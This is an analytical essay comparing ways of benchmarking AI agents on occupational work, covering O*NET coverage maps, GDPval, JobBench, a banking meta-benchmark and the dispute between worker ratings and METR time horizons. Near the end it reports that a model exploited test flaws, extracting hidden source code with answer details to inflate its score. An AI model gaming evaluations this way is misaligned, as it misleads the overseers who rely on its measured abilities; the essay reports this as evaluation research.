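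The threshold of five prevents a task from being counted as covered because of a stray label. It is still low, since all five prompts may be about simple leases. A higher threshold would make coverage more meaningful, but tasks tested only by well-designed benchmarks with a few long problems would then be counted as gaps.

The choice of benchmarks also partly explains why Mercor covers more job families with fewer benchmarks than Wang and colleagues, who tried to include every agent benchmark related to work. Mercor selected for economic realism and variety, limited the number per job family so that software engineering wouldn't dominate, and generally required at least 25 public tasks. The Remote Labor Index, with nine public tasks, would fall short of that minimum.

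Mercor also left out benchmarks on which the best models already score near the maximum. It acknowledges that this can understate coverage of work that AI does easily. A task could then become a gap on the map because agents had become good at it, and a reader could wrongly conclude that nobody knew how well agents would do. This is a serious flaw for anyone tracking milestones, but it would be easy to fix by marking such tasks separately.

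The two studies offer different explanations for which work benchmarks cover. Wang and colleagues think benchmark makers choose work where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check, with little regard for economic value. Mercor finds that a task is more likely to be covered if its occupation has a larger total wage bill, and suggests that the field is starting with the largest labor markets. Both could be right. Benchmark makers may choose programming over management for convenience, and then, within law, choose lawyers over court clerks because lawyers' work is worth more. But Mercor prioritized economically valuable tasks when it picked its benchmarks, which could have produced some of the pattern it found.

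Mercor has a stake in these results. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation to expand its business in evaluations, training for AI models and infrastructure for companies' agents. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes that every job in the economy will need its own agents. A map that shows most work untested helps Mercor market its tests, and the company openly hopes to help fill the gaps. Its APEX benchmarks are part of the map, and it tagged them using prompts that it keeps private, so outsiders can't fully repeat the work. It compared the AI tags with human experts' tags only on APEX, not on other companies' benchmarks.

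Mercor calls its results provisional and warns that any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is, though it can't say by how much. Its cap on benchmarks per job family lowers measured coverage further in heavily tested fields such as software. The university researchers also found that testing is very uneven, using a different set of benchmarks, so that general finding doesn't depend on Mercor alone. The 90 percent figure is best treated as a rough estimate that is probably too high, since it comes only from Mercor's analysis.

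### Looser links in banking and in exposure indexes

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), written at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, addresses the narrower problem of how a bank can choose among AI models. It sorts 452 public benchmarks under O*NET's 41 general activities, then combines the activities into 38 areas of banking. It uses published scores for 288 models, so the bank does not have to run its own tests on each new release.

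The links are looser than in the other two studies because Hudson assigns whole benchmarks to activities, not individual tasks, and includes ordinary question-and-answer tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, counts toward analyzing information, judging the qualities of things and people, and using relevant knowledge. On average, a benchmark counts toward nearly four activities. Even with this loose matching, no public benchmark covers the physical or managerial activities, which is consistent with the near-absence of management tasks in Wang and colleagues' study.

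Each benchmark's influence depends on a weight,

$$w_b = d_b \times v_b \times r_b$$

where $d_b$ measures how far apart the top models score on benchmark $b$, $v_b$ how many recent models have a published score on it, and $r_b$ how recent those models are. All three run from 0 to 1. A test that separates the best models very well (0.9) but has few published scores (0.2), mostly from older models (0.3), gets a weight of 0.054. Hudson recognizes the awkward result that a specialized compliance test, which a bank might care about most, can count for almost nothing because few developers report it. How closely a test resembles banking work doesn't enter the weight at all.

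The system then treats every pair of models with scores on the same benchmark as players in a match and calculates ratings as in chess. This sensibly avoids averaging scores from tests of different difficulty, but the ratings only rank models against one another. The top model for "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" scored better than other models on tests filed under that heading, and it could still be unfit to make any decision at a bank. Hudson recommends the system for preliminary screening and doesn't offer it as a replacement for a bank's own evaluation. The loose links are tolerable for screening.

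*Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) links progress on language, reasoning and vision benchmarks to 52 human abilities, then uses those abilities to calculate an index of each occupation's exposure to AI. It does not test agents on each occupation's tasks.

Such an index can cover every occupation, including those with no benchmark of their own, and can change as soon as new scores come out. But it also assumes that a model's score reflects the same ability a person would use, and that this ability is a large part of what the job requires. Better reading scores would raise the exposure of every occupation in which reading matters, from judges to pharmacists, although a model that reads as well as a judge might still be a poor judge. The index may be useful for forecasting which jobs will come under pressure first, but evaluators can't use it to find out what remains untested.

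### From resemblance to evaluation

All these maps rest on a judgment that a benchmark resembles some kind of work. Wang and colleagues call this resemblance "relevance" and distinguish it from "representativeness", which requires a task to have the scope, context and complexity of the work in practice. A task can easily be relevant without being representative. They note on their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, that some tasks look like real work but need little knowledge of the field or only a few skills.

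They tried to measure the difference by counting labels. Only 8.5 percent of tasks involve more than three job families, while 27 percent involve just one activity and about a third involve four or more activities. These counts are a weak guide to realism, because plenty of real work stays within one occupation and a task with a single activity can be as hard and realistic as any other in the job. The labels also come from the task's instructions, which may mention many things that the agent never has to do well.

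For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026), a researcher at Mercor, had 12 junior accountants do simplified versions of four tasks from the company's accounting benchmark. They scored about 37 percent on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, got everything right in all 20 of its attempts and never needed more than ten minutes. The tasks are relevant to accounting, and the model is clearly better than the junior accountants at tasks like these. However, the article's subtitle says that AI "now outperforms junior accountants", which is a claim about an occupation. In the text, Barton limits the result to medium-length, well-defined tasks, which the evidence supports better. Junior accountants also have to deal with missing receipts and clients who don't reply, and the four tasks don't test how an agent would handle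 those problems.

*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses a task's activity, setting and product to judge how broadly a benchmark score applies. In one GDPval task, for example, the agent acts as a federal grants manager and creates a tool for assessing the risk posed by an applicant. Hua and colleagues conclude that this mainly tests inspection and design, though a labeling model could reasonably classify it as grant administration. The agent receives precise instructions and the reference materials, and experts compare its document with one made by a professional. Nobody uses the tool to review an application, and no approval, filing or audit follows. A high score is good evidence that the agent can produce this kind of document on request, but the task doesn't test the rest of the grants manager's job.

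Their example from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark built on old US Treasury publications, requires an even narrower output. The agent has to find monthly defense spending for 1940 and 1953, adjust for inflation and round the result. The score depends only on the final number, although an analyst's employer would also want the sources and the calculation so that a colleague could check them.

The same problem affects even the most heavily tested occupation. SWE-bench gives an agent a written problem and a copy of the software, then runs tests on the agent's fix. Hua and colleagues list abilities that the score doesn't measure, including clarifying what users want, reviewing other people's code, planning a release and maintaining the software for years. Programmers spend much of their time on such work. The thousands of labels in the Computer and Mathematical family therefore show that evaluators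 have tested parts of programming thoroughly, but there could be just as many labels if all the tests covered the same part.

Hua and colleagues ask benchmark makers only to limit their claims to what they tested, so a benchmark can meet their standard without reproducing a whole job. People find driving tests useful even though they leave out most of driving, but examiners have long experience of how people who pass go on to drive. There is much less evidence of this kind for agents, and an agent's strengths need not go together the way a person's do. Someone who can write a sound contract can almost always tell a client what it means, but an agent would have to be tested on each ability separately.

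The maps are more trustworthy about gaps than about coverage, because a benchmark with nothing resembling a court clerk's work almost certainly doesn't test it. But some gaps come from the choice of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues note that many fields with few agent benchmarks already have plenty of single-step tests, which their rules excluded. Law, for example, has LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tests. So the 0.3 percent for legal work means that evaluators have seldom tested agents on it, though they know a fair amount about how well models answer legal questions.

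Better labels could also make coverage more meaningful. Both mapping projects labeled the prompts, but a prompt can mention work that doesn't affect the score. A labeling model could read the scoring rule as well and label an activity only if an agent would lose points for skipping it. In the expense example, an agent might guess the right category for a doubtful payment without asking the colleague who made it. If it would still get full marks, the task shouldn't count as a test of interacting with others.

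## Benchmarks drawn from occupational lists and graded against expert standards

Benchmark makers can also start from the occupational list instead of matching their tasks to jobs afterwards. OpenAI did this for GDPval in 2025, and researchers mostly at American universities did it for JobBench in May 2026. Both groups used O\*NET to decide which work to test, but had to find the content of the tests elsewhere. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83 percent on GDPval and only 39 percent on the harder half of JobBench. Both benchmarks consist of professional work on a computer, and they share some occupations. The scores differ so much largely because the two groups used different methods to turn task statements into tests and to grade the results.

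### From GDP to 44 occupations

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the starting point for choosing its occupations. According to *GDPval*, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: professional services, health care, finance, manufacturing, information, government, real estate, retail trade, and wholesale trade. It assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, then picked the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. The final list has 44 occupations rather than 45, and their workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

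OpenAI used O\*NET to decide which occupations were mostly digital. GPT-4o, one of its models, classified every O\*NET task in an occupation as digital or not. Each task then got a weight that combined its three survey ratings:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{F_t}{7} + \frac{I_t}{5} + \frac{R_t}{100}\right)$$

where $F_t$, $I_t$ and $R_t$ are the task's frequency, importance and relevance, each divided by its highest possible value. An occupation qualified if digital tasks had at least 60 percent of the total weight.

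These weights barely distinguish common tasks from rare ones. Suppose 90 percent of workers consider two tasks relevant and rate both 4 for importance, but they do one every hour and the other once a year. The weights are 0.90 and 0.61, so the hourly task counts only about one and a half times as much. An occupation with many small digital chores could therefore qualify for the list even if its workers spend most of the day away from a computer. An occupation's place on the list is thus weak evidence that agents could be used for the work that fills most of its hours, though this doesn't make GDPval's tasks worse tests of digital work.

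### The experts' part

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years in the occupation (the average was 14) and accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. The recruits wrote 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that the expert produced, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a report. Other professionals reviewed each task an average of about five times and checked that someone else in the occupation could do it with the material provided. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 tasks, five per occupation. The median public task takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100 hours.

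O\*NET had a smaller part at this stage. Experts matched their requests to their occupation's O\*NET tasks, which helped OpenAI keep the set balanced. The experts supplied the client, the facts, the files and the standard of good work. Since O\*NET has no task instances, relying on experts for them is reasonable, because someone who has done a job for 14 years knows which instances are typical.

The experts could only choose tasks that produced a file a grader could open, and OpenAI excluded work that requires communication with other people, proprietary software, personal data or extensive tacit knowledge. A lawyer following these rules could contribute a contract but not the supervision of a legal assistant. Reviewers rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represent the occupation, but they rated each task separately, and 30 typical documents can still leave out most of a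 job. The public tasks correspond to 208 of 1,470 O\*NET task statements, or fewer than five per occupation.

### Comparing an agent's work with a professional's

OpenAI had professionals grade the public tasks from their own occupations. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables to rank, including the human expert's. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, so a model's score is based on nearly 2,000 comparisons. The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI removed model names from file names but did not change the style of the deliverables, and Grok, a model from xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.

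OpenAI measured how well two graders agreed by coding each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is the average of

$$1 - |g_1 - g_2|$$

over pairs of verdicts $g_1$ and $g_2$ on the same deliverable. Human graders reached 71 percent. That is lower than it sounds, since two people who tossed coins would reach 50 percent. A single verdict therefore doesn't mean much, but random disagreements largely cancel out over many comparisons.

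A preference that most graders share would not cancel out. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that little is known about what OpenAI does to make graders judge as a paying customer would and not by superficial qualities. Appearance does seem to affect grades. When OpenAI added a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files, mostly for formatting, the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. A real client would object to black squares too, so some of the effect of appearance on grades is fair.

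OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 and made it public, so that people who can't pay experts can score their own models. It agrees with human graders 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Its margin above chance is about three-quarters of the margin for human graders agreeing with one another. It can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that require internet downloads or programming languages other than Python. It agrees with humans less often on work by strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own output. Humans also agree less with one another about strong models, because those models' work is harder to tell from a professional's. The automated grader is thus least dependable for comparing the best models, and OpenAI still recommends human experts.

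### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

When GDPval was released, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged its work better than or as good as the human expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. GPT-5.4 reached 83.0 percent in March.

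A rate of 83 percent is well above parity, since graders would presumably have preferred a second professional's work about half the time, apart from ties, if that person had done every task. This left little room for improvement, which may be why the results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for its next major model, don't include GDPval.

The newest scores come from a version run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It runs models on GDPval tasks in its own harness and compares their deliverables with one another. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the three are effectively tied. The ratings work like chess ratings, with one DeepSeek model fixed at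 1600 as a reference point. Under the usual formula, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead means it should win about 82 percent of comparisons with that model. As Brand and Burnham note, this version leaves out the human deliverables, so its ratings can't be converted into a win rate against professionals. Current models very likely have a win rate above 83 percent, but the ratings don't show by how much.

### Duties that workers want to hand over

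In JobBench, Li and colleagues objected to choosing tasks by economic value, which they think treats agents as replacements for people. They started from WORKBank, a 2025 survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated the O\*NET tasks of their own occupations by how much they would like an AI agent to take them over, on a scale of 1 to 5. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average above 3 and ranked them by total wages, arriving at 35 occupations in ten job families. Within those, they kept duties that also scored above 3 and that they could turn into gradable work on a computer.

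Because of the survey, the benchmark focuses more on tedious work, such as checking sources and reconciling records, which an evaluator looking for impressive products might overlook. The survey doesn't establish whether agents will help workers or replace them. If an agent does the dullest third of a job, an employer could use it to improve workers' days or to employ fewer workers. Total wages also helped determine which occupations JobBench included, so the selection was still partly economic. Workers rated task statements, so their preferences may not extend to the particular cases that JobBench tests.

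Its 130 tasks fall into a main set of 65 and an easier set of 65. People recruited through the online platforms Prolific and Upwork sketched the tasks, and AI tools helped expand the sketches into full requests with reference files and grading criteria. The files often conflict with one another or contain gaps, and about half of the files in the main set are real public records. Tasks in the easier set have fewer of these problems and don't require a web search.

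JobBench has 4,631 yes-or-no criteria, about 36 per task, grouped into chains that follow the steps of an expert's reasoning. An agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. The score for a task is

$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r z_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of chain $r$, and $z_r$ is 1 if the agent met all its criteria and 0 otherwise. This prevents an agent from getting credit for the right figure if it reached it through a wrong inference. It also lowers scores a great deal. If an agent meets each criterion 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a chain of four only 66 percent of the time.

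In JobBench's May 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on the main set, 45.9 percent, using Anthropic's Claude Code as its harness. GPT-5.5 followed with 42.7 percent. Scores also depended clearly on the harness, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 36.9 percent in Claude Code and 30.6 percent in OpenClaw. Scores on the easier set were 26 to 31 points higher. These percentages count weighted chains and don't compare an agent with a person, so 45.9 percent on JobBench can't be compared directly with 83 percent on GDPval.

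Li and colleagues graded all of this with an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast. They found that its overall scores stayed within 0.7 points of those from Claude Opus 4.5, at about a twentieth of the cost. This is good evidence that the cheaper grader can replace the more expensive one, but both could make the same mistakes, which only a comparison with human experts would reveal. The researchers also dropped any task on which agents had completed 90 percent or less of the chains across all their attempts combined. This removes impossible criteria, but also hard work that no agent of the time could do.

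The 45.9 percent figure is almost certainly out of date. Meta presented Muse Spark 1.1 as the leader on JobBench when it launched the model in July 2026, according to *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, a notice from ACTION, a research institute that supported the benchmark. The developer site Tenten reports that Meta's comparison for the later Muse Spark 1.3 put Claude Opus 5 ahead.

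### Two tests for one reporter

One of the O\*NET tasks that reporters most want to hand over is checking "reference materials, such as books, news files, or public records" for relevant facts. An evaluator could turn this into an easy test by giving the agent a draft article and one table and asking whether a figure in the two matches, which would only require finding the right cell.

JobBench's website describes a much harder version from the benchmark's main set. The agent works for an investigative desk in Connecticut that is looking into lead in drinking water. According to some of the files, several water systems around Hartford exceed the federal action level of 15 parts per billion, but according to others, investigators didn't identify water as the hazard in any of the homes they examined. State data exist only for 2017 to 2019, because Connecticut didn't submit figures for the next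 three years. Referrals of children rose 30 percent after officials changed the threshold, so the rise may not mean that more children were exposed. A stricter limit of 10 parts per billion is final but not yet enforceable. The agent has to produce a pitch memo, a workbook with three sheets and a log that verifies at least 15 sources.

A careless agent could write a fluent, alarming and incorrect story from these files. Both the easy test and the hard one fit the O\*NET statement, so they would have the same label on a map of benchmarks. The hard one is difficult because the evidence conflicts and the agent isn't told which parts to distrust.

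Li and colleagues contrast this task with one from GDPval, in which a reporter edits a story from a packet of sources and returns a single article. They argue that GDPval leaves out the burden of verification because someone has already assembled the packet. This is true of that task, but GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, and one example is weak evidence about the other 29. Brand and Burnham found that more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research and depend on web access. In those tasks, the agent has to find at least some of its own material.

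JobBench also has a problem with small samples, because its main set contains only one task for reporters. On that task, the older Claude Opus 4 scored 43 percent and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 percent, although the newer model did far better on the main set as a whole. One task is too little evidence to conclude that Opus 4 is the better reporter. Scores for single occupations on JobBench are mostly noise, and GDPval's five public tasks per occupation are only a modest improvement.

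### Activity, setting and product

In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, published the same month as JobBench, Hua and colleagues propose a way to keep such differences visible. They argue that benchmark makers usually label their tests at the wrong level. "Legal" is too broad, because lawyers advise clients, keep records and inspect documents, and an agent may do one of these well and another badly. "Retrieval" is too narrow, because finding a document is only part of an investigation. A label such as "browser task" identifies the environment but not the kind of work the agent failed at.

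Hua and colleagues meant their 18 activities to sit between these levels. They removed the occupational vocabulary from 8,372 O\*NET task statements and used software to group the statements by meaning into 108 clusters. A panel of experts then merged the clusters over four rounds, using summaries from an AI model. The panel rejected versions with 38, 39 and 16 activities before accepting the one with 18, so the number depends a good deal on judgment. Hua and colleagues call the list a starting point that others can revise or replace.

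The first of their three reporting steps is to name the activity and say which parts of it the tasks leave out. The others are to describe the setting and define the product. The setting includes the materials and tools, what the agent may decide in its role, and the stage at which it joins the work. For the product, they suggest asking whether the agent used the right materials, whether it stayed within its role, and whether the next person has what they need to check or continue the work.

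The two reporter tasks share an occupational label but differ in which of these steps the agent performs. GDPval's agent starts at the editing stage with its sources already selected, while JobBench's agent starts before anyone has decided whether there is a story. JobBench also requires a verification log, which an editor could use to check the claims. Neither task includes an editor who asks questions or sends the piece back.

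The cases that Hua and colleagues reviewed from GDPval, OfficeQA Pro and APEX-SWE each have a different strength. Experts can judge qualities in GDPval's grants management tool that no fixed rule would capture. OfficeQA Pro's question about defense spending has a numerical answer, so anyone can easily repeat the grading. The upload script in APEX-SWE has to run and change the state of a working system, which is closer to practical consequences than producing a document. However, the test doesn't include access reviews, a plan for undoing the change or approval from the system's maintainers.

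Following the steps would make benchmark claims more honest, but it wouldn't show how well a score on one instance predicts performance on another. An agent could do well on one benchmark and badly on another that reports the same activity, setting and product, because the second has harder cases. Hua and colleagues leave how tasks are sampled and how reliable graders are out of their scheme, and those matter most for predicting how an agent will do on untested work. To measure how well one score predicts another, evaluators would have to run agents on many instances of the same activity.

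### What a high score supports

Graders considered GPT-5.4's work at least as good as an experienced professional's in about five of six comparisons. Each request included all the information needed, and the output was a file. This is strong evidence that agents can produce a wide range of professional documents. Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to be useful, but mainly by changing how people do their jobs, with more time spent on planning, delegating and checking.

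To test how much the complete requests matter, OpenAI cut them to 42 percent of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. Newer models may handle this better, but the standard GDPval score wouldn't measure that because its requests supply the context. OpenAI lists this among the benchmark's limits and says it is working on versions with more interaction.

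The time that people spend checking also limits what a high win rate is worth. OpenAI estimated the expected time for a task if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the work when it isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the review time, $w$ the model's win rate and $H$ the time a professional would take alone. On the public tasks, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional at producing a deliverable, but with a win rate of 39 percent the whole procedure was only 1.12 times faster. If the other figures stayed the same, raising $w$ to 83 percent would make it about 2.2 times faster. Even a model that never lost would make it only about 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend nearly two hours on the review, and further savings would have to come mainly from faster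 checking.

A win rate also treats all losses alike. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29 percent of the losses as bad or worse, including roughly 3 percent as catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23 percent, they thought the model's work was better. An employer might accept many slightly weaker reports but not one recommendation to commit fraud. OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates of savings leave out the cost of such mistakes.

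JobBench is stricter about what its scores can support. It describes its tasks as US-centered and document-heavy, with no real-time collaboration or long-term work in an organization, and advises against using the benchmark to decide whether an AI system can replace workers.

Epoch AI tried a more direct check by giving agents its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average against the standards that Epoch applies to people. One research organization doesn't represent 44 occupations, and this percentage isn't comparable with a win rate. But the agents had to gather the context themselves, which GDPval's experts had already done when they wrote their requests.

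## Worker ratings and the effect of task length

GDPval and JobBench cover a few dozen occupations each, partly because people had to write or sketch every task. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 6,648 O\*NET tasks by having another model write the test cases and asking workers only to judge the answers. On average, workers considered 60 percent of the answers usable without changes, and long tasks did only slightly worse than short ones. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds instead that success falls steeply as tasks get longer. The disagreement matters because most tests are much shorter than the projects that make up a job. If length hardly affects success, a good result on a two-hour task is decent evidence of how a model would perform on a two-week one.

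### Test cases for thousands of tasks

Mertens and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group started with the 18,786 tasks in release 29.2 of O\*NET and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 where a language model could save a worker at least 10 percent of the time. This filter is looser than the 50 percent threshold used in earlier research on exposure. It mainly drops physical tasks and keeps many that involve only some writing.

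GPT-5 then wrote six instances of each task, each about 150 words long. Each instance had to describe one realistic situation, include all the information needed and require only a text answer. GPT-5 also checked the instances, and the researchers dropped 232 tasks for which it couldn't produce enough valid ones. The July 2026 version of the study has ratings for 12,078 instances, with at most two per task. These instances cover nearly 58 percent of the tasks that passed the filters.

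Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each instance in no more than 700 words. The raters were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through Prolific. They first confirmed that the instance was realistic and representative, and the researchers replaced any that a worker rejected. Nobody told the raters that the answers came from AI. The researchers replaced about 43 percent of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems. They ended up with 60,845 ratings.

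Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean that someone would have to redo most or all of the work, and scores of 4 to 6 mean that the answer is useful after editing. A 7 means that the answer just meets the requirements and is usable as delivered. An 8 means that it matches the quality of an average worker, and a 9 means that it is better than that. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as a success, so an answer that needs one sentence corrected is a failure. The success rate would have been 49.7 percent with a threshold of 8 and 27 percent with a threshold of 9. These figures can't be compared with GDPval's win rates, because the raters had no human answer to compare with the AI's and had to rely on their own idea of average work.

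### A nearly flat curve

The workers also estimated how long each instance would take a person. The median was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80 percent ranged from half an hour to 25 hours. Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation

$$p(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.02 \,-\, 0.27 \log_{10} T)}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of success and $T$ is the time the task takes a person. The part in parentheses is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. $T$ has to be in minutes. The equation then gives 60 percent for the median task, in line with the overall average, whereas in hours it would give 71 percent.

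A task of 1.5 hours is 90 minutes, and the logarithm of 90 is 1.95. The log-odds are therefore $1.02 - 0.27 \times 1.95 = 0.49$, which corresponds to a success rate of 62 percent. For a task of 15 hours, the logarithm is 2.95, the log-odds are 0.22 and the success rate is 56 percent. Making the task ten times longer lowers the success rate by only six or seven percentage points.

Success varied more between job families:

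| Job family | Success rate | Average length (hours) | Change in log-odds when length rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Computer and Mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 |
| Office and Administrative Support | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14 |
| Personal Care and Service | 65.5% | 2.9 | −0.39 |
| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | +0.06 (not significant) |

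Legal had the lowest success rate of the 22 families and repair work the highest. The filters removed physical repairs and kept the paperwork, so this ranking doesn't mean that AI models are better at fixing engines than at law. The slopes for single families are also uncertain. Legal has only 600 ratings, and its slope could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.5, so the table doesn't show that task length is irrelevant to legal work.

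Newer models did better by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On 1.5-hour tasks, the best models went from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer.

Mertens and colleagues project that if progress continues at that pace, success rates on most of these tasks will reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on length, or 85 to 96 percent at the quality of an average worker. They consider this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Calling it an upper bound seems too confident, since the newest model they tested dates from August 2025 and their data can't show whether progress has sped up since. The projections also cover only self-contained questions with written answers.

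### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Until November 2026 it used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of the successful attempts. An agent then tries each task about six times, and a program checks the results. For agent $j$, METR fits the curve

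$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j \log_2 t$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\alpha_j$ reflects how capable the agent is and $\beta_j$ how quickly its success falls with length. At 50 percent success the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$. METR also reports the horizon at 80 percent, which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success averages about 50% on tasks of that length but varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an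 experienced employee may need much less than two hours for a two-hour task.

Success rates fall much more steeply with task length in METR's data than in the worker ratings. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours and a 50 percent horizon of 17.4 hours. Its success rate dropped by 30 percentage points when tasks became less than six times longer. At the slope in the MIT study, the same drop would require tasks to become more than 100,000 times longer.

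Mertens and colleagues also fitted their equation to METR's original data and got a slope of −1.08, compared with −0.27 for their own data. If success starts at 60 percent, a tenfold increase in task length would reduce it to 34 percent on METR's tasks and 53 percent on theirs. The slope for any one model is probably steeper than −1.08, because pooling strong and weak models flattens the curve. The two horizons for Mythos Preview imply a slope of about −1.85.

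METR published its newest estimates on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had to add longer tasks to measure this because only five of the earlier 228 took people 16 hours or more, and it considered any time horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

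Cheating also makes the strongest models hard to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The model's 50 percent horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust, but concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

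### How fast a wave arrives

Mertens and colleagues use "crashing waves" to describe a pattern in which success depends sharply on task length, so AI models quickly go from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", success improves gradually at every length.

Even METR's results imply that success rates rise gradually. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 49 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 4.9 hours, a sixfold difference. METR's curve is symmetrical, so success should fall from 80 to 20 percent over a 36-fold range of task lengths. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months takes about 19 months to grow 36-fold, so models would take about 19 months to go from 20 to 80 percent success on tasks of a given length. At the pace in the MIT study, the same improvement would take nearly eight years.

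Evaluators who test every major model would notice either change as it happened. But 19 months is not much time for a developer that has to improve its security before agents can do a dangerous task reliably, and 20 percent may already be too high if an agent can try again.

### Why the slopes differ

Some simple explanations don't account for the whole difference from METR's slope. METR's original data include tasks that take seconds, but when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest ones, the slope only went from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but half of the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 or more to explain the whole difference. Subject matter doesn't explain it either, since Computer and Mathematical, the family closest to METR's tasks, has a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the average for all families.

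Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that part of METR's curve is flat: tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But most tasks in the MIT study take between 1 and 10 hours, where METR's curve is steep, so the flat part can't explain why the two results differ.

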